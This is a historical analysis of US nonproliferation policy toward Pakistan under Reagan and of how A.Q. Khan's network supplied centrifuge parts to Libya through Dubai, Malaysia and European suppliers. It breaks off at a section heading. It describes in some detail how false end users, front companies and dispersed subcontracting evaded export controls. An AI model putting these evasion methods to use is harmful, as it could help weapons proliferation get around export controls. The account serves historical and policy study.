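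Reagan raised the nuclear programme with Zia in a private talk of about twenty minutes on 7 December 1982, according to the Reagan Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982). The record of that talk and Reagan's talking points are still secret, in the library's file *Pakistan Reagan/Zia Private Meeting* (1982). The best evidence of what he said comes from a paper that American diplomats gave Pakistan's foreign minister in May 1984. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quoted it in the agency's memo *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986). According to the paper, the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, transferred technology for one, violated international safeguards or reprocessed fuel without them. It described these as the points Reagan had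 made in December 1982. The National Security Archive's *Findings that General Zia Had "Lied" About Pakistani Nuclear Activities* gives the same list but takes it from Adelman's memo, so it is not independent evidence.

This no-transfer condition was looser than it needed to be. Shultz had written of "sensitive nuclear technology", which plainly includes centrifuges. The 1984 paper referred to technology for a nuclear device, and a government looking for an excuse could have argued that this excluded centrifuges because they make reactor fuel. American officials probably meant the broader sense, since Norman Wulf of the arms control agency listed "sensitive technology transfers" among the red lines in 1987. But neither Shultz nor Adelman suggested a way to check whether Pakistan was complying with the condition.

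### Five per cent

The 1982 list omitted enrichment, although it was the part of the programme closest to producing a bomb. Washington tried to add it in 1984, and the outcome is the best-documented test of how these conditions worked.

Zia had told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, about the level a power reactor needs. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes how US agencies then argued over a letter to get the promise in writing. The Pentagon wanted to warn of the "gravest impact" if Pakistan broke it. Adelman wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began stockpiling weapons.

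On 12 September 1984, Reagan wrote to Zia that enrichment above 5 per cent "would have the same significance" as the acts the two men had discussed in 1982, and the same implications for American aid. Neither the letter nor the draft talking points for the ambassador who was to deliver it stated the penalty, but anyone who compared the letter with the May paper could work it out.

Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and would do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration. He did not mention the 5 per cent enrichment limit, and said he had "some misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures". US officials considered replying firmly and delaying notification to Congress of a sale of Sidewinder air-to-air missiles. On 5 March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

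By June 1986 Pakistan had broken the promise. Adelman wrote to the White House that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for one or more nuclear devices, that Zia had "lied to us again" when Americans confronted him that April, and that production had continued since. Washington had so far only "jawboned", and he argued that more words without action would reinforce Zia's belief "that he can lie to us with impunity". He proposed that Reagan halt all steps towards new military sales until the end of September while the administration reviewed its options. He thought Zia would "blink", partly because he valued the aid and partly because he already had some bomb-grade material and could do without making more.

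Adelman's memo contains the toughest advice in the declassified record, but even he was proposing something close to a bluff. He wanted Zia to have to choose between American aid and enrichment before the United States let him have both. He assumed that Washington would not want to end aid, and admitted that it might have to back down if Zia held firm. Accepting Pakistani enrichment might then be the "least bad" outcome.

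The White House didn't take his advice. Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington in July 1986, and the State Department's briefing book suggested telling him that Congress needed to see some quiet restraint. Junejo told the press that Pakistan would keep uranium enrichment below 5 per cent. A year later Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that American information showed enrichment above 90 per cent at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said Washington "will have to accept my word".

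Pakistan never agreed to inspections to verify the limit. When Representative Stephen Solarz asked for independent verification in May 1986, officials in Islamabad called it an intrusion on their sovereignty. Inspectors would have added little here, since American intelligence detected the breach without them and Washington still imposed no penalty. Onward transfers were harder to police, because enrichment took place at a known site that the Americans were watching, while a sale could pass through brokers and workshops in half a dozen countries. By 1986 Zia also had good reason to think that Washington would not punish him for breaking a promise, even if it found out.

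### Certifying that there was no bomb

In 1985 Senator Glenn and others wanted to make aid depend on a presidential statement that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon, which no president could honestly have signed. The White House and its allies in Congress secured a weaker text, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. A senator defending the amendment in the Congressional Record (1995) recalled it as a way to use aid as leverage against a Pakistani bomb. But it allowed aid to continue while Pakistan was developing a bomb, as long as it did not yet have one.

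The certification then depended on the meaning of "possess". The administration had defined it to include having all the elements of a device and being able to assemble them in a short time. Adelman warned that, by that standard, he could not see what basis his agency would have for a convincing certification in 1986. Six months earlier, the Pentagon's intelligence agency had received, and was trying to confirm, a report that Pakistan had already "produced an atomic weapon". The State Department's briefing book for Junejo's visit said that Kahuta at full capacity could make material for several devices a year. It also gave the department's assessment that Pakistan did not possess one. That autumn, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a device.

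The second half of the certification was easier to make because it was a forecast. In *Scope Paper Official Visit of Pakistan Prime Minister Mohammed Khan Junejo*, Murphy (1986) told Shultz that "we believe" aid programmes of $3.2 billion and $4.02 billion were contributing to American non-proliferation goals.

This arrangement discouraged candour. The Wilson Center documents show that US officials feared that if the Pakistanis told them the truth about the programme, the president would be unable to certify and the aid would stop. Zia's promise not to embarrass Washington suited both governments. In early 1987 Khan and Zia each spoke publicly about Pakistan's ability to build a bomb. Murphy, the assistant secretary responsible for the region, warned that Zia was close to openly breaking "his pledge not to embarrass the President". By then Pakistan had been breaking the enrichment limit for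 at least a year, but Murphy was worried about the promise that kept this out of the news.

American analysts kept collecting evidence and writing frankly about it, but senior officials avoided a formal conclusion that would have triggered the law. The same problem would have arisen with the no-transfer condition. An official who uncovered a Pakistani sale to Libya would have given the president a reason to cut off the Afghan resistance.

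### The Pervez case and the Solarz amendment

A smuggling case led to another law. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to export 50 krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Under a plea bargain, he was deported instead of imprisoned. Arch Turrentine, an arms control official, wrote afterwards that some in the State Department may have held back for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan, and that the outcome had sent an "erroneous signal" that Washington was relaxed about the bomb. Congress responded in August 1985 with the Solarz amendment, which cut off aid to any country that illegally sought American goods for a nuclear explosive, though the president could waive the cutoff on security grounds.

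Its first test came in July 1987, when customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, for trying to buy 25 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, along with beryllium for weapons. Pervez had tried to bribe an official for an export licence. His notebooks contained the phrase "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant". His associate Inam ul-Haq, who ran a front company for Khan's laboratory, slipped out of the country just before he could be arrested.

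Adelman wanted to invoke the amendment and withhold a waiver until Pakistan stopped its illegal buying and accepted verified limits on enrichment. He feared that the State Department's lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law. The department told Congress that a hasty reaction would weaken Reagan's position with the Soviets over Afghanistan. Representative Jim Leach argued that the amendment's penalty was so drastic that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial cut in aid instead.

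Armacost flew to Islamabad in August and asked for practical steps he could show to Congress. Zia accused Washington of wanting to "get one Pakistani in order to hang the entire government" and said the steel had twenty or more uses. Armacost replied that the only apparent use for that grade was in a centrifuge. Zia promised tighter rules on buying in the United States.

Armacost also told Zia that the State Department had failed to get details of the customs investigation, but that "we did alert" Pakistan to a problem that needed urgent attention. "I understand the idea of warning", Zia replied. Richard Barlow, a former CIA analyst who worked on the case, later told an interviewer, in an account reported by Dawn, that State Department officials had tipped off the targets of secret arrest warrants and had illegally approved exports. Barlow says he lost a later Pentagon job for accusing colleagues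 of lying to Congress about Pakistan, so he has a grievance. The Armacost exchange shows that some kind of warning took place, but not that anyone revealed the arrests in advance.

On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, Reagan certified in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1987) that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Two weeks later the State Department's intelligence chief wrote that the buying network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

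Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it in the same order. In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988* (1988), he formally found that the goods were for a Pakistani nuclear explosive device, then certified that withholding aid would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives and would jeopardise the common defence. Barlow says it was the only time a president ever invoked the amendment. The introduction to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) says that Reagan refused to invoke it, but a note further down the same page says that he invoked it and then waived it.

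The same order waived the Symington amendment until 1 April 1990. Congress had let the earlier exemption lapse in September, which halted new aid commitments, and then approved one of thirty months instead of the six years Reagan wanted. *Pakistan after Reagan* (1988), from MERIP's magazine on Middle Eastern affairs, describes a six-week interruption in aid that winter as a sharp reminder to Islamabad. It was the only interruption of the Reagan years, and it ended with the release of $480 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan* reported that Glenn called the decision "a severe blow to nuclear nonproliferation".

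The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said the Solarz waiver applied only to past conduct, so another smuggling case could have triggered the law again. It also said Pakistan continued to honour "crucial nonproliferation criteria", presumably the red lines that were still intact, including the ban on transfers. Pervez won a retrial, pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990.

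### The case for the policy

Reagan's officials had serious reasons to tolerate the programme. Pakistan was the supply route to the Afghan resistance, and Shultz saw the war as both a drain on Soviet resources and the most visible proof that Washington would resist Soviet expansion. CIA analysts predicted in September 1985 that if the United States cut aid over the bomb, Zia would reduce his support for the resistance and work harder on nuclear weapons, and that he might even fall from power. British and Australian diplomats expected Pakistan to seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the aid stopped. If these forecasts were right, cutting aid would have damaged the war effort and left Pakistan with the bomb anyway.

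Officials also saw arms sales as a non-proliferation policy. A State Department intelligence report of February 1984 argued that conventional weapons could make Pakistan feel secure enough to find a nuclear option "less attractive and unnecessary". The policy was weak because, as Shultz acknowledged, fear of India drove much of the programme and the United States was unwilling to guarantee Pakistan's security against an Indian attack. Hummel had concluded in 1979 that little short of such a guarantee would work. F-16s were a poor substitute, especially as Indian officials saw them as possible carriers for a Pakistani bomb.

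The United States sold Pakistan an advanced radar warning receiver to protect its influence over the country's nuclear conduct, despite a known risk that Pakistan would share the technology with China. CIA officials warned in 1982 that Pakistan would probably let China see the receiver, which Zia wanted. Shultz and others favoured supplying it anyway. A National Intelligence Council paper argued that refusing would be a "serious blow to U.S. worldwide nonproliferation efforts" because Washington would lose its influence over Zia.

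The policy's one arguable success was that Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998. Preventing a test had been the main aim since 1979, but a test mattered less than officials had assumed. By 1985, Energy Department experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons without one.

Meanwhile, American diplomats kept trying to stop other countries from supplying the programme. Cables from 1981 and 1982 record Pakistani purchases and attempted purchases in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey. In 1985 Washington alerted West Germany to an order for aluminium tubes placed by the front company that later appeared in the Pervez case. Bonn replied that the tubes had not shipped and that the firms would need a licence. Turkey was less helpful over inverters. Officials thought such efforts could delay the programme but not stop it.

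This campaign is the strongest evidence that the United States never fully tolerated the programme. But it targeted goods entering Pakistan and did nothing to control what left the country. Washington could also see potential buyers, since the same set of cables shows American diplomats trying to talk Belgium out of selling Libya a plant for processing uranium.

### The cut-off of 1990 and the return of aid

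Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but US aid to Pakistan continued for more than a year. On 5 October 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989) repeated, almost word for word, Reagan's certification that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In March 1990, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1990) extended the Symington waiver to April 1991. In October 1990, however, Bush did not renew the certification, and all military aid and most economic aid stopped.

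Pakistani commentators concluded that Washington had enforced its law as soon as it no longer needed their country, a charge American officials denied. The year and a half between the Soviet withdrawal and the cut-off is weak evidence against the charge. So is an account of American talks with Pakistan in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), drawn from a British government file. The State Department's Reginald Bartholomew told the Pakistanis that the president could not possibly certify while they held finished nuclear cores. They had moved on two other American conditions but said that domestic politics made it impossible to destroy the cores. By then Pakistan had the main parts of a bomb, and the evidence was harder to explain away than in 1986. But Reagan had signed the certification four years earlier even though Adelman thought the case for it was doubtful under the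 administration's own definition of possession.

The 1990 aid cut-off also removed the penalty for breaking the no-transfer condition. Reagan had threatened to end security assistance if Pakistan passed the technology on, but now there was no assistance left to withdraw. Opponents of an ultimatum had warned in 1982 that Washington would lose its direct influence over the programme if it stopped aid. Khan's dealings with Iran had begun by 1990, and those with Libya and North Korea came later. Whether firmer handling would have prevented any of these dealings is a separate question.

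Sanctions weakened over the next decade. Congress later narrowed the Pressler amendment to military assistance, as OpenJurist's text of *22 USC 2375* shows. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, both faced new penalties, but Congress began lifting them within two months, starting with those on credits to buy American wheat. A law passed that October let the president waive some economic sanctions for a year, and a later defence budget made that power permanent. India benefited more than Pakistan, which remained ineligible for most aid because of its unpaid debts and General Pervez Musharraf's coup in October 1999.

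The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Pakistan a necessary ally again, and Washington lifted the sanctions. *Reagan envoy found Pakistan superb liar on nukes*, a GPS Daily news report on the declassified Walters cables, puts aid since then at nearly $20 billion. George W. Bush's administration proposed a five-year package of $3 billion, close in size to the one Reagan had offered in 1981. Congress funded the first year, 2005, after Khan had confessed. It asked for reports on Pakistan's help in dismantling his network, but the Congressional Research Service found that Congress did not make the money conditional on that help.

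## How a network for buying parts became a network for selling them

By the mid-1980s Khan had working centrifuges, a list of firms that could make the parts, and middlemen practised at getting those parts past customs. He had put all this together to bring equipment into Pakistan, but he could also use it to export equipment once he had customers and something to sell them.

Khan had parts to sell because KRL was upgrading its centrifuges. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, the tube that spins. The P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel, which is stronger, so it can spin faster and each machine enriches more uranium. As the laboratory switched to P-2s, its P-1s became surplus, and the double orders that Laufer reports added to that surplus. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) attributes the network's move into selling to this excess inventory. It adds that Khan had spent years and much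 money assembling suppliers from a market that exporting governments had deliberately kept fragmented, and that other states would pay to avoid doing the same work.

The surplus explains what Khan could deliver, but probably not why he started selling. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), he met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered centrifuge technology, which Libya declined as too demanding. Tahir, the network's organiser in Dubai, later told Malaysian police that Khan had held talks with Iran about centrifuge designs in about 1984 or 1985, joined by Heinz Mebus, a German engineer and friend from his student days. Both contacts came years before KRL finished its move to the P-2. If Khan was already looking for buyers, his double orders look more like purchases for resale than poor stock control. Clary wrote before Libya disclosed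 the 1984 meeting, and he may have reversed the order of events.

Khan's foreign partners also had a reason to want new customers, since a supplier who had equipped Kahuta could expect fewer orders once the plant was running. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, list Khan's motives as money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls, and add that exports gave his collaborators more business. One supplier, the British engineer Peter Griffin, also defended the trade on principle. He told the journalist Steve Coll, in an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), that the world was safer "if everybody's got a big stick".

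KRL advertised its nuclear products. From 1987 its scientists published papers on centrifuge construction that Western governments would have kept secret, and Albright and Hinderstein suspect that these also served as a catalogue. *The A. Q. Khan network*, a 2007 study by Breivik and Toft for Norway's defence research institute, describes brochures for nuclear products on the laboratory's stand at a Karachi arms fair in November 2000. Investigators later found a KRL promotional film in Libya.

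### The man in Dubai

B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan, took over his family's trading company in Dubai in 1985 and won contracts to sell air conditioners to KRL. Through this work he met Khan and the Europeans who supplied centrifuge parts. Most of what outsiders know about his dealings comes from his own statements to the Malaysian police, which the Inspector General of Police (2004) published in a press release.

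Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He moved them through Dubai onto an Iranian merchant ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in local currency, which arrived in two briefcases and was kept in an apartment Khan used on his visits.

The network sold parts through the same channels it had used to buy them. Goods had been reaching Pakistan through the Emirates for at least a decade. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since their time at Delft, sent an American oscilloscope that way in the early 1980s. A free port that hid Pakistan's name from a Dutch exporter could also hide Iran's or Libya's, with little change to the forwarding agents or the paperwork.

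The network also stored equipment in Dubai. Libya agreed to buy P-1 technology from Khan in 1991, but a UN embargo the following year interrupted the deal and left much of the equipment there. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen some of this equipment and received part of it. The network could evidently sell one customer's undelivered order to another.

### One order, from Tripoli to Shah Alam

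In September 2000 Libya received two sample P-2 centrifuges. It then ordered 5,000 machines and later doubled the order to 10,000. A P-2 has about a hundred different parts, so the order came to roughly a million pieces. KRL's cast-offs could not fill it, so the network had to have the parts made.

Tahir first planned to make some of them in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, an engineer who had worked for Siemens. He then turned to Malaysia, where he had gained residence by marrying a Malaysian in 1998. The police found a short feasibility note, dated 10 March 2001 and apparently signed by Griffin, that recommended machine tools for a factory. The factory was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Shah Alam, which had about thirty permanent staff and belonged to an oil-services group. Tahir presented the parts as components for the petroleum and gas industry. According to Laufer, he signed a contract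 for 25,000 aluminium components in December 2001.

The price usually given in the literature, including by Laufer and by Breivik and Toft, is $13 million. The Malaysian police, who had SCOPE's records, valued the order at 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. The higher figure probably comes from mistaking ringgit for dollars. At $13 million, the parts would have averaged more than $500 each, even though they included thousands of flanges and clamp holders.

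Albright and Hinderstein put SCOPE's share at 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. This probably refers to types of component, since SCOPE's records list 14 of the roughly one hundred types in each machine. It can't refer to the number of pieces, because 25,000 out of a million is 2.5 per cent. By either measure, the best-known factory in the affair made a small part of the plant, and that part was among the easier ones to make.

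SCOPE bought its metal from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The police counted 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes and said none of it was on a control list. Some of Bikar's own papers appear in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), published by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington research group that Albright heads. These papers complicate the police account in several ways.

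In October 2001, before the contract, Bikar's Singapore office was faxing its German parent for an urgent delivery of "preforms", tubes and rods machined part of the way to their final shape. A delivery note from that November records a sale to SCOPE's predecessor company, with Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as the contact. The metal was for motor housings and never went to Malaysia. Bikar sent it to a firm in Switzerland for machining, and the finished housings went to Turkey, where another branch of the network fitted the motors. A single part of a Libyan centrifuge thus had a Malaysian buyer, a Singaporean seller, a Swiss machinist and a Turkish assembler, and each could describe its own role as an ordinary transaction.

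The police had said that the metal was uncontrolled and that SCOPE lacked the know-how to make rotating parts. A June 2002 invoice to Tinner is harder to reconcile with that account. Besides preforms for the P-2, it lists high-strength aluminium tubes suited to the rotor of the P-1. Such tubes appear on international lists of goods with nuclear uses and normally need an export licence. ISIS says that another Malaysian company near SCOPE made the rotor tubes. The police may still have been right about SCOPE's own abilities, but they did not mention the other company.

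The papers also show how closely Tinner watched quality. In March 2002 Bikar asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the delivered tubes, which came from a Russian firm, were poor. At Tinner's request, SCOPE had faxed drawings of 15 tubes to document the faults. Tinner later worked with the CIA and has said that he falsified some components, but ISIS infers from his complaints about the tubes that he was still trying to make good centrifuges.

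Tinner had told SCOPE's staff that he needed to protect trade secrets. He collected each drawing when the part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file. Simple deception was enough because the parts were hard to identify. Malaysia's nuclear regulators examined photographs of them and could not say with confidence that they belonged to a centrifuge. They wrote that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components".

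The police had reasons to be generous to the company. According to Breivik and Toft, the owner of SCOPE's parent company was the son of the serving prime minister. They also report that American officials doubted the claim of innocence. Because the regulators had difficulty with the photographs, that claim is easier to believe about the machinists than about everyone in the chain.

### False names in Dubai

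SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Its parent company said it had sold them in good faith to Gulf Technical Industries, a firm Griffin had set up there in 2000, as Energy News Bulletin reported. The packing lists, however, show that all four shipments went to a company called Aryash Trading. An earlier consignment, in August 2002, carried Gulf Technical Industries' address, but on Tinner's instructions it went to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya.

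Other workshops also declared a false end user, usually in Dubai, where the network repacked the goods for Libya. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, an extract from a *New York Times* report, says the last Malaysian shipment left Dubai labelled "used machinery" aboard the BBC China, the German-owned ship on which Italian officials later seized it.

The use of false end users succeeded for the same reasons as Pakistan's own purchases in the 1970s. Most of the goods had legitimate uses, and each government saw only one sale. Braun and Chyba (2004) point out in *Proliferation Rings* that nothing prevents a European engineer from advising a Dubai company or a Malaysian factory if the end use is disguised well enough.

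### Who did what

The network gave each kind of work to people who already knew the trade, many of whom had supplied Kahuta. The table is based on Tahir's statements, with additions from Albright and Hinderstein and from Breivik and Toft. Tahir was in trouble when he named these men, so his claims are allegations unless other evidence supports them.

| Person | Base | Reported work on the Libyan order |
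|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Dubai | Contracts, payments, repacking and forwarding |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Valves, and finding European makers for other parts |
| Marco Tinner, his son | Switzerland | Machine tools for SCOPE |
| Urs Tinner, his son | Malaysia | Supervision of production at SCOPE |
| Peter Griffin | Dubai, then France | Layout, lathe, furnace and training for a workshop in Libya |
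| Gotthard Lerch | Switzerland | A failed attempt to buy pipes in South Africa |
| Gerhard Wisser, Daniel Geiges, Johan Meyer | South Africa | Equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it |
| Gunas Jireh, Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Castings, motors and electrical equipment |

Lerch had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment that had supplied several secret weapons programmes, including Pakistan's. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since at least the 1980s. The South African evidence is firmer than most, because Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant, and Geiges told the BBC that he knew it was going to Libya. The evidence against Griffin is the weakest. He said that he had sold Pakistan everything he legally could for two decades, but denied any part in the onward sales. British and Emirati investigators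 dropped their inquiries without charging him, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had reported that he was found guilty.

The IAEA names 13 countries where firms or individuals made or shipped goods for Libya's P-2 order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. All except Pakistan belonged to the NPT. The agency does not say that the suppliers knew what they were supplying. According to Breivik and Toft, its director general had already said in March 2006 that the whole affair involved 30 companies in 30 countries.

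Some of these governments had also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on stricter export rules after India's 1974 nuclear test. Membership did not always keep sensitive items from the network. Albright and Hinderstein found that firms in South Africa and Turkey could import such items from other members with almost no check on their use, because everyone assumed that the two governments were enforcing the rules. Malaysia was not a member and had no law covering the parts SCOPE made, so the network could manufacture them there unchecked.

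### The money

Clary cites estimates that Libya paid between $50 million and $100 million, and American officials used the higher figure. How the network's members divided the money is not public, although Libya gave the IAEA detailed records of its payments. If the SCOPE contract, one of the largest known manufacturing jobs, really cost $3.4 million, it took up only a few per cent of the higher total. That would leave plenty of room for profit, even allowing for costlier parts such as motors and rotors.

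Customers did not always get what they paid for, and they couldn't sue because the purchases were secret. Libya bought P-1 information in 1991 and thought it poor value. It also paid for the South African pipes, which never arrived.

### What still had to come from Pakistan

Khan lost his post at KRL in March 2001. SCOPE got its contract nine months later and began shipping the following year. The trade no longer depended on Khan controlling a laboratory or on goods passing through Pakistan. Metal, machining, motors, power supplies, gas-handling equipment, shipping and finance all came from elsewhere.

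Pakistan still supplied some things, including the first complete centrifuges that Libya received. Tahir said that a Pakistani airline had also flown out uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, though the IAEA never established where the gas originated. Most importantly, the knowledge came from Pakistan. The IAEA concluded that Libya's centrifuge know-how "originated from one source", while intermediaries coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. Once a manual has left the country, anyone with a copy can use it to order parts.

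The P-2's rotor was the exception, because nobody outside Pakistan is known to have managed to make it for the network. KRL had taken years to master the rotor. Meyer's company, Tradefin, tried to make it from maraging steel and failed, and the shipments that reached Libya contained no rotating parts. The Libyan workshop that Griffin allegedly equipped may have been intended to fill such gaps. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya originally wanted the workshop for spares and extra machines, but might have had to use it for whatever the network could not produce.

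The date mattered a great deal for American policy. In 1994, inspectors at Pakistan's ports and airfields could have found two containers of centrifuges. By 2002, they could have checked every crate leaving the country and still missed the whole SCOPE order, because it was not shipped from Pakistan.

### Why the watchers looked the wrong way

Western agencies knew many of these suppliers well and had watched some of them since the late 1970s. Laufer writes that the agencies still "completely missed" Khan's change from importer to exporter because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. Breivik and Toft give a slightly different account, in which analysts noticed the doubled orders but could not understand them.

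Their confusion is understandable. Kahuta's early centrifuges broke down so often that, according to an intelligence official whom Clary cites, the first cascades were devastated within five years, so the laboratory would have needed many spares. KRL also padded its purchases deliberately. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, a collection of posts on the affair, summarises reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that the laboratory hid forbidden components inside larger "junk" orders, to disguise them or to swamp export officials. An order for twice the necessary parts could therefore be for spares, camouflage or resale, and an analyst who saw only the order could not tell which.

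Pakistan never stopped importing, either. Slebos's firms sent it about one shipment a week through the 1990s. Ernst Piffl, a businessman convicted of selling centrifuge parts to Pakistan, helped German intelligence, and Khan kept ordering from his firm until 2001. From that correspondence the Germans learned that Slebos was to handle a shipment of bearings, which the authorities intercepted. This was good intelligence work, but it tracked goods bound for Pakistan, and even a perfect record of Khan's purchases would not have shown who would finally use them.

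Agencies could have learned more from Khan's travels and customers, and to some extent they did. Albright and Hinderstein write that by the early 1990s agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran. In the mid-1990s, inspectors in Iraq found a record of Khan's offer to sell help with centrifuges and weapons. Ignorance is a poor excuse for how little governments did from then on, because they had evidence that he was selling.

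### A ring, a star or a loose association

Scholars began arguing over how the network was organized almost as soon as it became public, because the answer affects how governments should disrupt the next one.

Braun and Chyba coined the term "proliferation rings" for groups of developing countries that trade weapons technology among themselves, each supplying what another lacks. Their main example is an apparent exchange of North Korean missiles for Pakistani centrifuge technology. They feared that such countries would depend less and less on suppliers in the industrial world, until export controls were "moot". Governments would then have to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons, since they could no longer cut off the supply.

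The Libyan order does not fit that forecast well. It relied on Swiss, German and British engineers, machine tools from Britain, France, Spain and Italy, and aluminium from European and Russian suppliers. Braun and Chyba treat the order separately, as the work of a private network centred on Khan and a few KRL colleagues, and they ask how his European consultants could keep working for so many years. Their question implies that better controls in rich countries could still have done a lot to hinder the network.

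Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, disputes the view that the threat is decentralised. He describes the networks as stars, with a hub such as Pakistan supplying buyers who lack the tacit knowledge to get far by themselves. He advises putting pressure on the hub with benefits, credible threats and clear red lines. Washington had given Pakistan benefits and red lines since the early 1980s, but had made no threat that Zia believed.

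Tahir gave the Malaysian police a third description, of a "loose network" with no rigid hierarchy and no head or deputy head. Most people would have called him the deputy, so he had good reason to say this. But his account of the SCOPE order partly supports the description, since he seems to have run the order from Dubai with little help from anyone at Kahuta.

Much of the disagreement comes from mapping different things. Montgomery's star fits the designs and the friendships, which both spread from one centre. Mebus knew Khan from Berlin, Slebos knew him from Delft, and Khan paid for Tahir's wedding, which according to Breivik and Toft was the only time most of the network gathered in one place. A map of who made and shipped the parts would have many centres, with Dubai the busiest. Clary's emphasis on the global spread of precision manufacturing explains more of that map, since he was writing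 about a world in which a country could have centrifuge parts made abroad without the factory understanding what it was making.

General Pervez Musharraf's government partly tested the star theory when it retired Khan in 2001, and the orders continued. In October 2003, two weeks after the Italian authorities seized the SCOPE parts, Tahir sent a consignment of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai to Libya, and by his account it arrived without trouble. This does not refute Montgomery, because Khan kept his freedom and his contacts, and other people already had copies of the designs. But it suggests that pressure on Khan had to come before he had taught his trade to the rest of the network.

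## What Libya, Iran and North Korea received and how far it took them

The damage Khan's sales did depends on how much sooner they let each buyer enrich uranium. Nobody can observe the programme a country would have had without help, so every estimate involves some guesswork. The record of what the buyers received is also uneven. Libya handed over its equipment, Iran admitted to some purchases after inspectors confronted it, and North Korea has let no inspectors in since 2009.

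### Libya's first machines

Libya was trying to build centrifuges before it bought any from Khan. From the early 1980s, a foreign expert worked on a design with Libyan technicians at the Tajura research centre. He had reportedly worked for a German firm, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. When he left in 1992, they still had no working centrifuge. Those years are the best guide to what Libya could have done without Khan, though it had the expert's help.

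Libya at first told the IAEA that it had turned to the network in 1995. In early 2007, members of the network gave the agency information inconsistent with this account, and Libya then supplied a longer history. Crail points out in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions concealed early contacts but did not indicate an attempt to keep a weapons capability. The corrected history includes the January 1984 offer, which Libya refused because it lacked the people and the industry.

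Talks in late 1989 and January 1991 led to the deal for the L-1 centrifuge, the IAEA's name for the P-1, but the UN embargo later interrupted it. Some drawings and components had arrived by then, but no complete machine. The IAEA had few documents to check Libya's account against, since Libya said it had lost the paperwork in repeated reorganisations. The agency therefore called the account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses to express less confidence than "consistent".

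In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. Its engineers did not complete a successful test of a single machine until October 2000. They then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none of them when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Libya says it used no uranium in its tests. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on some equipment, but after testing centrifuge parts that Pakistan sent in 2005, they accepted Libya's explanation that the particles had come from abroad with the machines.

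The 200 sets of components may have arrived without rotors. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that SCOPE's neighbour in Malaysia made its aluminium rotors for these machines. Bikar's invoice for suitable tubes dates from five years after the other parts arrived. If the sets did lack rotors, Libya was laying out cascades for 92 machines when it had rotors for little more than 20, which would help explain why no cascade was complete.

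### What the large order could have produced

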